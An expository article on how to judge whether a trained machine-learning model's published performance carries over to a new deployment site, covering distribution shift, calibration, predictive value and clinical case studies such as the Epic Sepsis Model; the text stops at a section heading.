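# Methods for assessing the reliability of trained machine learning models across deployment sites

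## What a reliability claim about a trained model says

A trained machine learning model is a fixed rule that takes in data about a case and returns an output, such as a patient's risk of dying in hospital. Developers test the model on cases whose answers they already know and publish how well its outputs matched them. Other organisations that want to use the model need to know how far the published figures apply to their own cases.

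Suppose a vendor offers a hospital a model that flags patients likely to have a certain disease. The vendor tested it on several thousand patients at a large teaching hospital in another region, and the results look good. The hospital has to decide whether that test is sufficient or it needs to run its own.

### A model together with its conditions

A *trained model* here means one whose parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) no longer change, so the same input gives the same output, or the same spread of outputs, wherever the model runs. A *deployment site* is one setting of use, defined by its population, equipment, ways of recording data, staff, workflow and period. Period is included because a hospital may change as much over five years as two hospitals differ from each other. A *label* is the true answer against which testers check an output, such as a diagnosis confirmed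 by biopsy.

*Reliability* is how often a model's outputs are good enough for a stated use under stated conditions. Engineers included conditions in the definition long before anyone applied it to machine learning. In the opening chapter of a handbook on software reliability engineering, Michael Lyu defines software reliability as the probability of failure-free operation for a specified time "in a specified environment". *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes similar wording from an international standard and adds that testers should measure accuracy on cases representative of expected use.

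The clause about the environment is needed because a program's inputs determine whether it ever encounters the faults it contains, according to a note to the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, reproduced in the software company Squoring's manual. For example, a fault in how a program handles leap years does not affect a customer who never enters a date. Two customers with identical copies can therefore see different failure rates. Software engineers describe a customer's inputs with an operational profile, which gives the probability of each kind of input. "The model is 92% accurate" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the environment in which the figure holds.

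### Expected loss at the source and at the target

The missing piece has a standard notation. Let X be the input, Y the label and f the model, and let the loss ℓ be a number for how bad an output is, for example 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The *source* is the setting whose labelled data are already in hand, with distribution P over inputs and labels. The *target* is the setting where someone wants to use the model, with distribution Q. The two quantities of interest are the average losses

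$$E_P[\ell(f(X),Y)] \qquad \text{and} \qquad E_Q[\ell(f(X),Y)].$$

The two expected losses use the same model and loss function and differ only in the distribution, shown by the subscript. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict from demographic information whether a person has a job. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. With a loss of 1 for each error, the expected loss is 0.30 under P (West Virginia) and 0.39 under Q (Maryland).

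P and Q can differ in several ways. The usual names for these differences come from two ways of factoring a joint distribution, which *Out of distribution learning in bioinformatics* presents together: P(x, y) = P(x)P(y | x) and P(x, y) = P(y)P(x | y).

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relation of outcome to input, P(y | x), stays the same. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* gives the hypothetical example of a blood glucose device trained on obese younger men and then used on older men who are not obese. Under *label shift*, the frequency of outcomes, P(y), changes while the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same. For example, influenza is common in January and rare in July, but it causes much the same fever in both months. Under *concept shift*, P(y | x) itself changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning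 on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a program that sorts news articles into local and world news, where the right answer for the same article depends on where the newspaper is. In a clinical example, a hospital treats early and aggressively, so its patients deteriorate less often than patients with the same readings elsewhere.

These categories overlap more than their names suggest. A patient with a fever is more likely to have influenza in January, when influenza is more common, so label shift normally changes P(y | x) as well as P(y). Label shift is distinct because P(x | y), the distribution of inputs for each outcome, stays the same, so an assessor can reuse information about it from the source.

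For the hospital's decision it helps to split the change in expected loss in two, as Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, do. Write R_P(x) for the average loss on cases with input x at the source, and R_Q(x) for the same at the target. Then

$$E_Q[\ell]-E_P[\ell] = \big(E_Q[R_P(X)]-E_P[R_P(X)]\big) + E_Q[R_Q(X)-R_P(X)].$$

The first term is the effect of a different mix of inputs. Estimating it requires labelled cases from the source but only unlabelled inputs from the target. The second term is the effect of a changed relation between input and outcome. Without further assumptions, estimating it requires labels from the target. Cai and colleagues point out that estimates of the first term are also limited, because nobody can estimate R_P(x) for inputs that the source never had. If the teaching hospital treated only adults, its records contain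 no information about the model's errors on children.

### What the performance figures measure

"Good enough" covers several properties, and a model can keep one of them at a new site while losing another. *Discrimination* is the ability to rank cases. Its usual measure, the c-statistic or AUC, is the probability that a random case with the outcome gets a higher score than a random case without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *Calibration* is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten patients given a 10% risk will have the outcome. The *O:E ratio*, a coarse check on calibration, is the number of observed events divided by the number expected from the model's predictions. A ratio below 1 means the model overestimates risk on average.

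The c-statistic depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it does not measure whether the predicted risks themselves are accurate. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its c-statistic in their data was 0.91. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the c-statistic unchanged, although even a woman whose tumour was almost certainly malignant would then get a predicted risk below 1%.

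*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, performed over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the model predicted 5.6%, a ratio of observed to expected deaths (O:E) of about 0.73. By the end, the figures were 2.8% and 7.6%, a ratio of about 0.37. The c-statistic, which measures discrimination, moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, so a hospital that checked only discrimination would not have noticed that the model was increasingly overestimating risk.

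Three further measures apply once users set a threshold above which the model flags a person. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom the model does not flag. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have the disease, which is what a doctor looking at a flag needs to know.

### One model, two prevalences

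Suppose the hospital's model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% at every site. The *prevalence* of the disease, the share of patients who have it, is 20% at site A and 2% at site B.

| Per 1,000 patients | Site A (20%) | Site B (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 160 | 16 |
| Patients without the disease | 800 | 980 |
| False flags | 80 | 98 |
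| Positive predictive value | 160/240 ≈ 67% | 16/114 ≈ 14% |

The general formula follows from Bayes' theorem, as *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* shows:

$$\text{PPV}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{prevalence}+(1-\text{specificity})(1-\text{prevalence})}.$$

Two in three flags are correct at site A, while site B has about six false flags for every correct one. The same model is used at both sites, and it flags sick patients at the same rate in both places, as it does healthy patients.

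Whether 14% is too low depends on what the doctors do after a flag and how serious each site considers a false alarm, which cannot be determined from error rates or any other statistical measure. For ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues describe a commonly recommended threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. By that standard, six false flags per correct one would be tolerable, and site B could use the model. Some of the clinicians whom developers consulted about ADNEX would set the threshold as high as 40%, or three false flags for every two correct ones. By that standard, site A can use the model but site B should not.

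The example also assumes that sensitivity and specificity do not change with prevalence. According to *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve*, this holds only if disease status alone affects the test result. That is seldom true at real sites. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) describe a study of ovarian tumour models at 17 centres, in which 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. With sensitivity fixed at 80% and specificity at 90%, positive predictive value would fall from 74% to 47%. But the c-statistics were also lower at the other centres, at 0.85 to 0.93 depending on the model, compared with 0.90 to 0.95 at the specialist centres. Correcting a published figure for local prevalence therefore helps but may not be enough.

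### A general method and a general verdict

Testers distinguish kinds of validation by where the data come from. *Internal validation* uses held-out data from the population on which the developers built the model. *External validation* uses data from another place or a later time. *Local validation* uses data from the site that plans to use the model. For the hospital in the example, the vendor's test is external validation at best, and it may be only internal if the vendor also built the model at that teaching hospital.

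People usually call a model "validated" without saying where it was validated. Van Calster and colleagues object that one external validation is a "snapshot" of one place and period, and they recommend local validation before a hospital uses a model. They also argue that a prediction model is never truly validated, since even good results at tens of varied sites give no complete guarantee for the next one. That is true of nearly all empirical knowledge, and would count equally against a drug trial. Their better argument is the empirical finding that performance differs a great deal between sites, by an amount that can be measured.

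Part of the disagreement over whether reliability can be assessed "in general" comes from confusing two questions: whether there is a general *method* that works for any model at any site, and whether there can be a general *verdict* that a given model is reliable at every site.

The simplest general method comes from statistics and uses N labelled cases drawn at random from a distribution and not used to build or choose the model. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the accuracy in the sample differs from the true accuracy by δ or more is at most 2exp(−2Nδ²). With 1,000 cases and a margin of five percentage points, that is about 1.3%. The result holds for every model and every distribution. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, a survey of the philosophical literature, Grote, Genin and Sullivan (2024) explain that statistical learning theory gives such guarantees only for the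 distribution from which the tester drew the cases. If the vendor tests the model on 100,000 patients instead of 1,000, it learns E_P almost exactly, but the hospital learns nothing more about the gap between E_P and E_Q.

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) belongs to a line of work whose theorems do apply across distributions. They bound the error at the target by the error at the source plus a measure of how much the two distributions differ. This method is also general, and it also gives a number for a particular site only after someone has measured or assumed the difference for that site.

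To call a model reliable in general is to claim that E_Q[ℓ] stays below some tolerance for every Q. With no restriction on Q, this is false of any model that makes mistakes, because there could be a site whose cases are exactly the ones it gets wrong. A defensible claim therefore specifies a range of sites or conditions. Developers of automated vehicles do this when they state an operational design domain, the roads and weather in which the system is meant to work. Philosophical accounts include the same restriction. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define robustness as relative stability under changes to something else, such as the deployment distribution. The field of use determines which changes one can reasonably expect and how much loss of accuracy is acceptable. Computational reliabilism, which Grote and colleagues treat as a leading account of when people may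 trust a model's output, lists four general safeguards, namely validation, robustness analysis, a history of use and expert judgement, but what satisfies each one differs from field to field.

### Choosing the reference class

If every verdict needs a range, someone has to choose it, and this raises the *reference class problem* from probability theory. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach observed in 1949 that to give a probability for a single event, one must first place it in a class of similar events, and that the same event belongs to many classes with different frequencies. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* quotes his advice to take the narrowest class "for which suitable statistics can be compiled".

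Suppose the hospital is small and rural and uses scanners from a certain manufacturer. The model might have done poorly at rural hospitals but well at hospitals with those scanners. Neither class contains the other, and there may be only three rural hospitals with those scanners, none of them tested. Under Reichenbach's rule, the hospital should use ever narrower classes, and the narrowest class of sites is the hospital itself. Even that may be too broad for a particular patient. Singh and colleagues imagine a model with 85% accuracy at one hospital and 83% at another, where the small drop in average accuracy hides a serious drop in some subgroup.

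Testing a reliability claim about a narrow class of patients takes a lot of data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that an external validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group. Reaching 100 cases takes about 500 patients at a prevalence of 20% and 5,000 at 2%. To get the same precision for a subgroup that makes up a tenth of patients, also with 2% prevalence, the hospital would need 50,000 patients in total.

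*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) treats probabilities as things people construct and argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem. It separates a metaphysical version, which troubles only those who believe that each event has a single true probability, from the epistemic question of which class to use. For reliability claims, the metaphysical version largely disappears because the subscript on the expected loss specifies the distribution, but the epistemic question remains because the hospital still has to choose which evidence to act on.

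Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* that the problem eases when one makes predictions about many individuals at once. If two models fit the data equally well but often disagree, the cases on which they disagree form a reference class, and outcomes in that class will count against at least one of the models. This works for patients because there are thousands of them. It helps much less when choosing among classes of hospitals, where the vendor may have results from five sites and the decision concerns a sixth.

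## Why one model performs differently at different sites

A vendor that tests one model at five hospitals will usually get five different results. The model's parameters are the same each time, so any variation that isn't due to chance comes from the hospitals. Hospitals differ in who their patients are, how staff take and record measurements, what counts as a case of the disease, and what doctors do before and after the model gives its output.

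Most of these differences appear in the history of the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs and is often hard for doctors to recognise early. Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released the model in 2018 to warn staff which patients were at risk. Epic's own tests at three sites gave a c-statistic between 0.76 and 0.83. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 stays in the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports a c-statistic of 0.63 for those stays. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

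### What counts as the outcome

Part of that gap comes from how Epic and the Michigan team evaluated the model, not from Michigan's patients. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had used billing data to decide who had sepsis and had dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and dropped any score that the model produced after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, because the two groups had defined the onset of sepsis differently.

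A later Michigan study of about 77,000 adults shows how much measured performance depends on which scores are counted, even with the same hospital, patients and model. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the c-statistic was 0.87 with scores from the whole stay and 0.62 with scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was 0.53, hardly better than chance, with scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test that doctors use when they suspect a serious infection. This range is wider than the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's. The researchers suspect that some of the model's inputs reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis, in which case the model performs well mainly when doctors no longer need its warning.

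Sites can also use the same name for a label but assign it differently. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test in which seven expert radiologists checked 100 chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia and all agreed on only 52. If one site takes its labels from a strict reader and another from a lenient one, the same model will have different error rates at the two sites even on identical X-rays. For delirium, a review of 27 studies found at least ten ways of diagnosing it, and staff checked for it anywhere from once in total to more than once a day.

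### Different patients

A site may have more patients of the kind the model gets wrong. Its patients may also be more alike, which lowers the c-statistic even if the model predicts each patient's risk as well as before. Age helps a model rank a 30-year-old and a 90-year-old by their risk of death, but it helps little in a clinic where everyone is about 80.

Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 cardiovascular disease models that allows a rough estimate of how much differences between patient populations affect performance. The median c-statistic was 0.76 in the data used to develop the models and 0.64 in external data. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised the external figure to 0.68, so about a third of the drop came from the external patients being more alike. The external data came from clinical trials, which tend to enrol similar patients, so this share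 of the drop could well be smaller in ordinary hospitals.

The best evidence on the role of patients in the Epic Sepsis Model's performance comes from a study of nine hospitals in one network, with more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained the figures for each hospital from the study's researchers for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The c-statistic was lowest, at 0.54 and 0.56, in the two hospitals where about 12% of encounters involved sepsis, and highest, at 0.72, in the two with the least sepsis (4.0% and 4.8%).

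A high sepsis rate does not by itself lower the c-statistic, because the measure compares patients with and without sepsis regardless of how many there are of each. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse at hospitals where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. The researchers attribute this to sepsis being harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people. This is plausible but based on nine hospitals, and the sepsis rate does not predict the model's performance well at some of them. One hospital with a rate of 6.5% had a c-statistic of 0.60, while another with a rate of 8.2% had 0.70.

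### Different equipment and recording

Two sites can have identical patients and still give a model different inputs. One clinic weighs its patients and another asks them what they weigh. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, describe such differences with an equation from the theory of measurement error. If X is the more precise measurement and W is the one at the other site, then

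$$W=\psi+\theta X+\varepsilon.$$

Here ψ is a constant shift, as when a new glucose monitor reads slightly high. The factor θ stretches or compresses the values, as when heavier people understate their weight by more. The last term, ε, is random error.

Measurement differences between sites affect discrimination and calibration differently. Suppose a model's only predictor, X, is normally distributed with variance 1 among patients with the outcome and among patients without it, and the two means differ by 1. The c-statistic is then Φ(1/√2) ≈ 0.76, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. If measurements at another site add random error with variance 1, the c-statistic falls to Φ(1/√4) ≈ 0.69. If they instead shift every value of X by the same amount, the ranking of patients and the c-statistic stay the same, but the predicted risks are all too high or all too low.

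More precise instruments can also cause problems. A model fitted to noisy values gives them little weight. At a site with precise values, it will rank patients better, but its predicted risks will be too close to the average. Luijken and colleagues also describe errors that depend on the outcome. For example, doctors who know that a model uses body weight may weigh the patients they are worried about and ask the others what they weigh.

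To see how large these effects could be, Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, simulated populations of a million people that differed only in how one input was measured. The c-statistic fell from 0.74 when the measurements matched to as low as 0.58 when they differed. The O:E ratio, which should have been 1, ranged from 0.89 to 1.19. They recommend running a similar simulation before a model goes into use, taking plausible values of ψ, θ and the random error from published studies. An assessor can do this before the new site has recorded any outcomes, if someone there knows how staff take the measurement.

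Staff, as well as equipment, can cause variation between sites. Van Calster and colleagues describe 40 clinicians who examined 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours at 19 hospitals. The share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20%, depending on the clinician. Clinicians with high figures had asked about it more thoroughly, and clinicians also disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy.

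### Shortcuts that hold at one site

A *shortcut* is a pattern in the inputs that predicts the outcome at the source for reasons that may not hold elsewhere. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied a shortcut in neural networks that read chest X-rays. They used 158,323 X-rays from three hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. A neural network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH had a c-statistic of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

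The figure of 0.931 was misleading even for the two source hospitals. The c-statistic was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. The combined figure can exceed both because it includes pairs with one X-ray from each hospital. Of all the pairs that match an X-ray showing pneumonia with one not showing it, about 73% consist of a Mount Sinai case and an NIH non-case. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH X-ray would order all of those pairs correctly. It would get about 2% of pairs wrong and do no better than chance on the remaining 25%, which gives a c-statistic of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this rule on their test set and got 0.861.

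The network could have used such a rule, since a similar network could identify the hospital system from the image in more than 99.9% of cases. Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by assembling groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varying each hospital's pneumonia rate while keeping the overall rate at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on internal data. When one had roughly ten times the rate of the other, performance improved on internal data but not in Indiana.

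Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the external figures are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.745 to 0.885 around 0.815. Some of the drop may also come from a difference in labelling, because curators read the reports to label the Indiana images, whereas software did this for the other two systems. There is no sign that combining the hospitals made the model worse at a new one, since networks trained on a single hospital reached only 0.725 and 0.756 in Indiana. The shortcut did make the internal test greatly overstate how well the model would perform at a new hospital.

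Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, looked for shortcuts without using a second site. They trained a model on 17,587 hip X-rays, and on held-out X-rays it had a c-statistic of 0.78. They then built new test sets in which the patients without fractures increasingly resembled the patients with them:

| Variables matched between patients with and without a fracture | c-statistic |
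|---|---|
| None (random sample of similar size) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables, including body mass index, pain and a recent fall | 0.67 |
| Patient variables and hospital-process variables, including scanner and order priority | 0.52 |

With everything matched, the model did no better than chance. It had apparently learned which kinds of patients get scanned on which machines and how urgently, but little about fractures. In a separate calculation, a model that used only hospital-process variables, without any images, reached 0.89, better than the image model.

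Badgeley and colleagues ran the same kind of matching test on a second hip-fracture model, built by another group. Its c-statistic stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer variables to match on. Image models therefore do not have to depend on shortcuts. The test can be done once, at the source hospital, before any new hospital is involved. However, it can match only on recorded variables, and it gives a reason to expect failure elsewhere without measuring how large the failure will be.

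### What doctors do with the output

A model can appear less accurate at a site where doctors act on its predictions, because treatment changes the outcomes. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of deteriorating, and the figure is accurate without extra treatment. About 40 of them deteriorate at a hospital that ignores the model, and about 20 at a hospital that gives them all a treatment that halves the risk. The ratio of observed to expected events (O:E) is 1 at the first hospital and 0.5 at the second. An assessor who sees only the data would conclude that the model overestimates risk at the second hospital, even though its estimates of untreated risk are accurate at both. As Van Calster and colleagues point out, nobody observes what would have happened to the treated patients without the intervention.

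Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In many studies, a patient counts as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts the doctor to order them, the patient is more likely to be labeled as having sepsis, and the alert is more likely to be counted as correct.

This problem affects the largest test so far of the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic released in 2022 and which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that were already using the second version. They found that sepsis rates had not changed after the switch, which is some reassurance about the labels. All four systems had previously used alerts from the first version,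 so switching to the second changed less than introducing a first sepsis alert would have.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | c-statistic | Score that catches 60% of cases | Positive predictive value at that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

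The second version performed better at every site than the first, whose c-statistics ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Its c-statistics fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers excluded scores from after the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. However, all four systems had tuned the model, so nobody can tell from this study how much of the gain came from tuning and how much from the new algorithm, or how the untuned model would perform.

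The sites still differed after tuning. The model scores patients from 0 to 100, and Michigan used a threshold of 14 while Emory used 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis present on arrival than sepsis that develops in hospital. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. Laboratory routines also differ. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. This removed 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan, so Michigan's 0.82 was calculated without many of the patients the model was meant to find.

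### Models that tie at the source

A developer can usually choose among many models that do equally well on held-out data. Suppose a hospital uses its portable X-ray machine only for very sick patients. A model that recognises the machine may then do about as well on that hospital's data as one that recognises diseased lungs, so testing on that data gives no reason to prefer either. At a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone, only the model that recognises diseased lungs will work.

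D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named this problem *underspecification* in their 2020 paper *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained groups of models that differed only in the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the starting parameter values. Models in the same group had almost the same accuracy on held-out data but differed more under conditions that the training data did not cover. In one example, they tested a set of models that look for diabetic eye disease on images from a type of camera absent from training.

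Later work found that the problem ranges from slight to serious, depending on the change of setting. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared many image models and found that accuracy at the source often predicted accuracy at the target closely. In those cases, models that tie at the source usually come close to tying at the target. The relation was much weaker for a set of tissue slides from different hospitals, the kind of change most relevant here. A hospital offered two models with identical published scores should therefore not assume that they will do equally well on its patients, whether they come from different vendors or are versions from one vendor that differ only in a retraining run.

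### Separating a change of patients from a change in the relation

All of these causes can produce the same drop in performance, but they call for different repairs. An assessor can first check whether the inputs differ between sites. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) provides software that computes a distance between the distributions at two sites, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. The software can also identify the hospital that is least like the others. Another common approach is to train a *membership classifier*, a second model that distinguishes source patients from target patients. If its c-statistic is near 0.5, it does little better than chance at telling the two groups apart.

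Neither number measures harm. A classifier may separate two hospitals perfectly because one records temperature in Fahrenheit, or because of some variable that hardly affects the prediction. Its output is more useful as a source of weights. Suppose it has learned from equal numbers of source and target patients, and let π(x) be its estimated probability that a patient with inputs x comes from the target. Then

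$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}=\frac{1-\pi(x)}{\pi(x)},$$

where p and q are the distributions of inputs at the source and the target. If an assessor gives each labelled target patient this weight, the weighted group has the source's mix of inputs. Should the model recover its original performance in the weighted group, the different mix explains the drop. If it does not, something else has changed, or the original figure was too optimistic.

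Cai and colleagues, whose comparison of West Virginia and Maryland appeared in the previous section, developed a finer version. Comparing error rates at the two sites makes sense only for inputs that occur at both, so they define a shared distribution S with density proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x)+q(x)). This is large where both sites have many cases and close to zero where either has almost none. With R_P(x) and R_Q(x) as the average loss at input x at the source and the target, the change in expected loss is

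$$\big(E_S[R_P]-E_P[R_P]\big)+\big(E_S[R_Q]-E_S[R_P]\big)+\big(E_Q[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q]\big).$$

The first bracket is the effect of moving from the source's mix of cases to the shared mix, so it grows if the shared cases are ones the model already predicted poorly at the source. The middle bracket holds the inputs fixed and measures the change in the relation between input and outcome. The last bracket is the effect of moving from the shared mix to the target's, including cases that were rare or absent at the source. To estimate the averages over S, the assessor weights source cases by π(x) and target cases by 1 − π(x). These weights never exceed 1, whereas the ratio p(x)/q(x) can be very large for a few patients and make the estimate unstable.

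A made-up example with two age groups shows the arithmetic.

| | Under 65 | 65 and over | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share at the source | 80% | 20% | |
| Share at the target | 40% | 60% | |
| Share in the shared distribution | 64% | 36% | |
| Error rate at the source | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| Error rate at the target | 5% | 30% | 20% |

The error rate rises by 12 percentage points, from 8% at the source to 20% at the target. In the shared distribution, it would be 10.4% with the source's error rates and 14% with the target's. The three bracketed differences are therefore 2.4, 3.6 and 6 points. The changed relation between inputs and outcomes accounts for the 3.6 points.

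The share of a performance drop attributed to concept shift depends on which patients the assessor averages over. The model's error rate among older patients rose by ten points. Averaged over the target's patients, 60% of whom are older, this increase contributes 6 points to the drop, as in the two-part formula of the previous section. Averaged over the source's patients, 20% of whom are older, it contributes 2 points. Both answers are correct, and they differ because the changed relation affects only older patients. A statement that "30% of the drop is due to concept shift" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which patients were used for the average.

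### The heart-valve registry

Reweighting gives one figure for the whole site. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, wanted to know which patients a model fails for. They object that the usual membership classifiers are linear and can rate a very unusual patient as typical, so they use an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses a patient's data into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. After training on source patients, it reconstructs similar patients well and unfamiliar ones badly, so its error measures how unusual a patient is. The developer can train it once and send it to every site, whereas a membership classifier needs the source data again for each new site. This moves part of the assessment to the developer, but each site still has to supply outcomes.

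Azizmalayeri and colleagues tried the method on a Dutch registry of patients who had received a new aortic valve through a catheter. They predicted death within 30 days for the 10,693 patients at the five largest hospitals. Each hospital in turn served as the external site for a model trained on the other four. They measured performance with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for a death, 0 otherwise). A lower score is better.

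At four of the five hospitals, the unweighted external result differed from the internal one. After weighting to match the development patients, the gap shrank or vanished at Hospitals 1, 3 and 4, which points to a different mix of patients as the cause. The gap remained at Hospital 5, where 2.7% of patients had died, compared with 3.4% at the other four. Weighting raised the figure only to 2.8%, so the measured characteristics did not explain the lower death rate. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that the relation between characteristics and death differed there.

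Next they classed patients at each hospital as unusual if their scores were above the 90th percentile among development patients. In all five hospitals, the model did markedly worse for these patients. At Hospital 4, the error rose gradually with dissimilarity and then jumped in the most unusual tenth of patients. Unusual patients were a substantial group at Hospitals 1, 4 and 5 and a small one at Hospitals 2 and 3.

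The Brier score makes these comparisons hard to interpret because it depends on how often the outcome occurs. Predicting the average risk for every patient gives a score of about 0.033 when 3.4% die and about 0.026 when 2.7% die. If unusual patients are also sicker, their Brier score will be worse even with perfectly calibrated predictions. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also found differences in the c-statistic, so death rates probably don't explain the whole difference. Hospital 5's lower death rate should improve its Brier score, so if the model did worse there, the reason has to be which patients died and not just how many.

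### From diagnosis to repair

If reweighting closes the gap, the model still works for patients like those at the source site. A site with few unusual patients can keep the model and withhold its output for them, as Azizmalayeri and colleagues propose for Hospitals 2 and 3. If many patients are unusual, withholding output would leave too many people without a prediction, so developers need to adapt the model using new data from those patients.

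If a gap remains but the model still ranks patients well, recalibration may be enough to correct predicted risks that are too high or too low. If the ranking has deteriorated too, the site needs a retrained model or an input that the old one lacked. If the model relies on a shortcut, it needs new training data in which the misleading pattern no longer predicts the outcome. Recalibration cannot help a model like the hip-fracture one, because that model had almost no ability left to rank patients correctly.

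These diagnoses assume that the patients at the two sites overlap enough and that labels mean the same thing at both, which the data often cannot confirm. If we compared Epic's billing-based cases with Michigan's clinical cases, the decomposition would show a large change in the relation between input and outcome, and retraining on Michigan's labels would correct for a difference in how cases were defined.

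Inputs must also mean the same thing at each site. Suppose two hospitals have identical patients, but the blood-pressure monitor at one reads ten points high. A membership classifier will distinguish the two groups of patients. Reweighting then matches patients on their recorded values, so it pairs patients whose true pressures are ten points apart and whose outcomes will therefore differ. The assessor sees both covariate shift and concept shift where there is neither, and the right fix is to correct the monitor. An unrecorded difference between sites, such as how ill patients are when they arrive, can also look like a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

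Treatment prompted by the model's output is even harder to correct for, because it changes the outcomes, and no weighting of the recorded inputs can undo that. If a hospital halved its patients' risk by treating them in response to the predictions, the model would appear to need recalibration. Lowering the predicted risks could then lead doctors to stop the treatment that had made the predictions too high. To learn how accurate the model is when nobody acts on its output, a hospital has to collect some results while its doctors cannot see that output.

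## Combining failure rates with a site's own mix of cases

If two sites differ only in their mix of cases, the second site can work out the model's failure rate without labelling any of its own cases. It takes the failure rate for each kind of case from earlier tests and weights it by how often that kind occurs locally. Software engineers developed this approach and learned where it fails before anyone applied it to machine learning.

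### The operational profile

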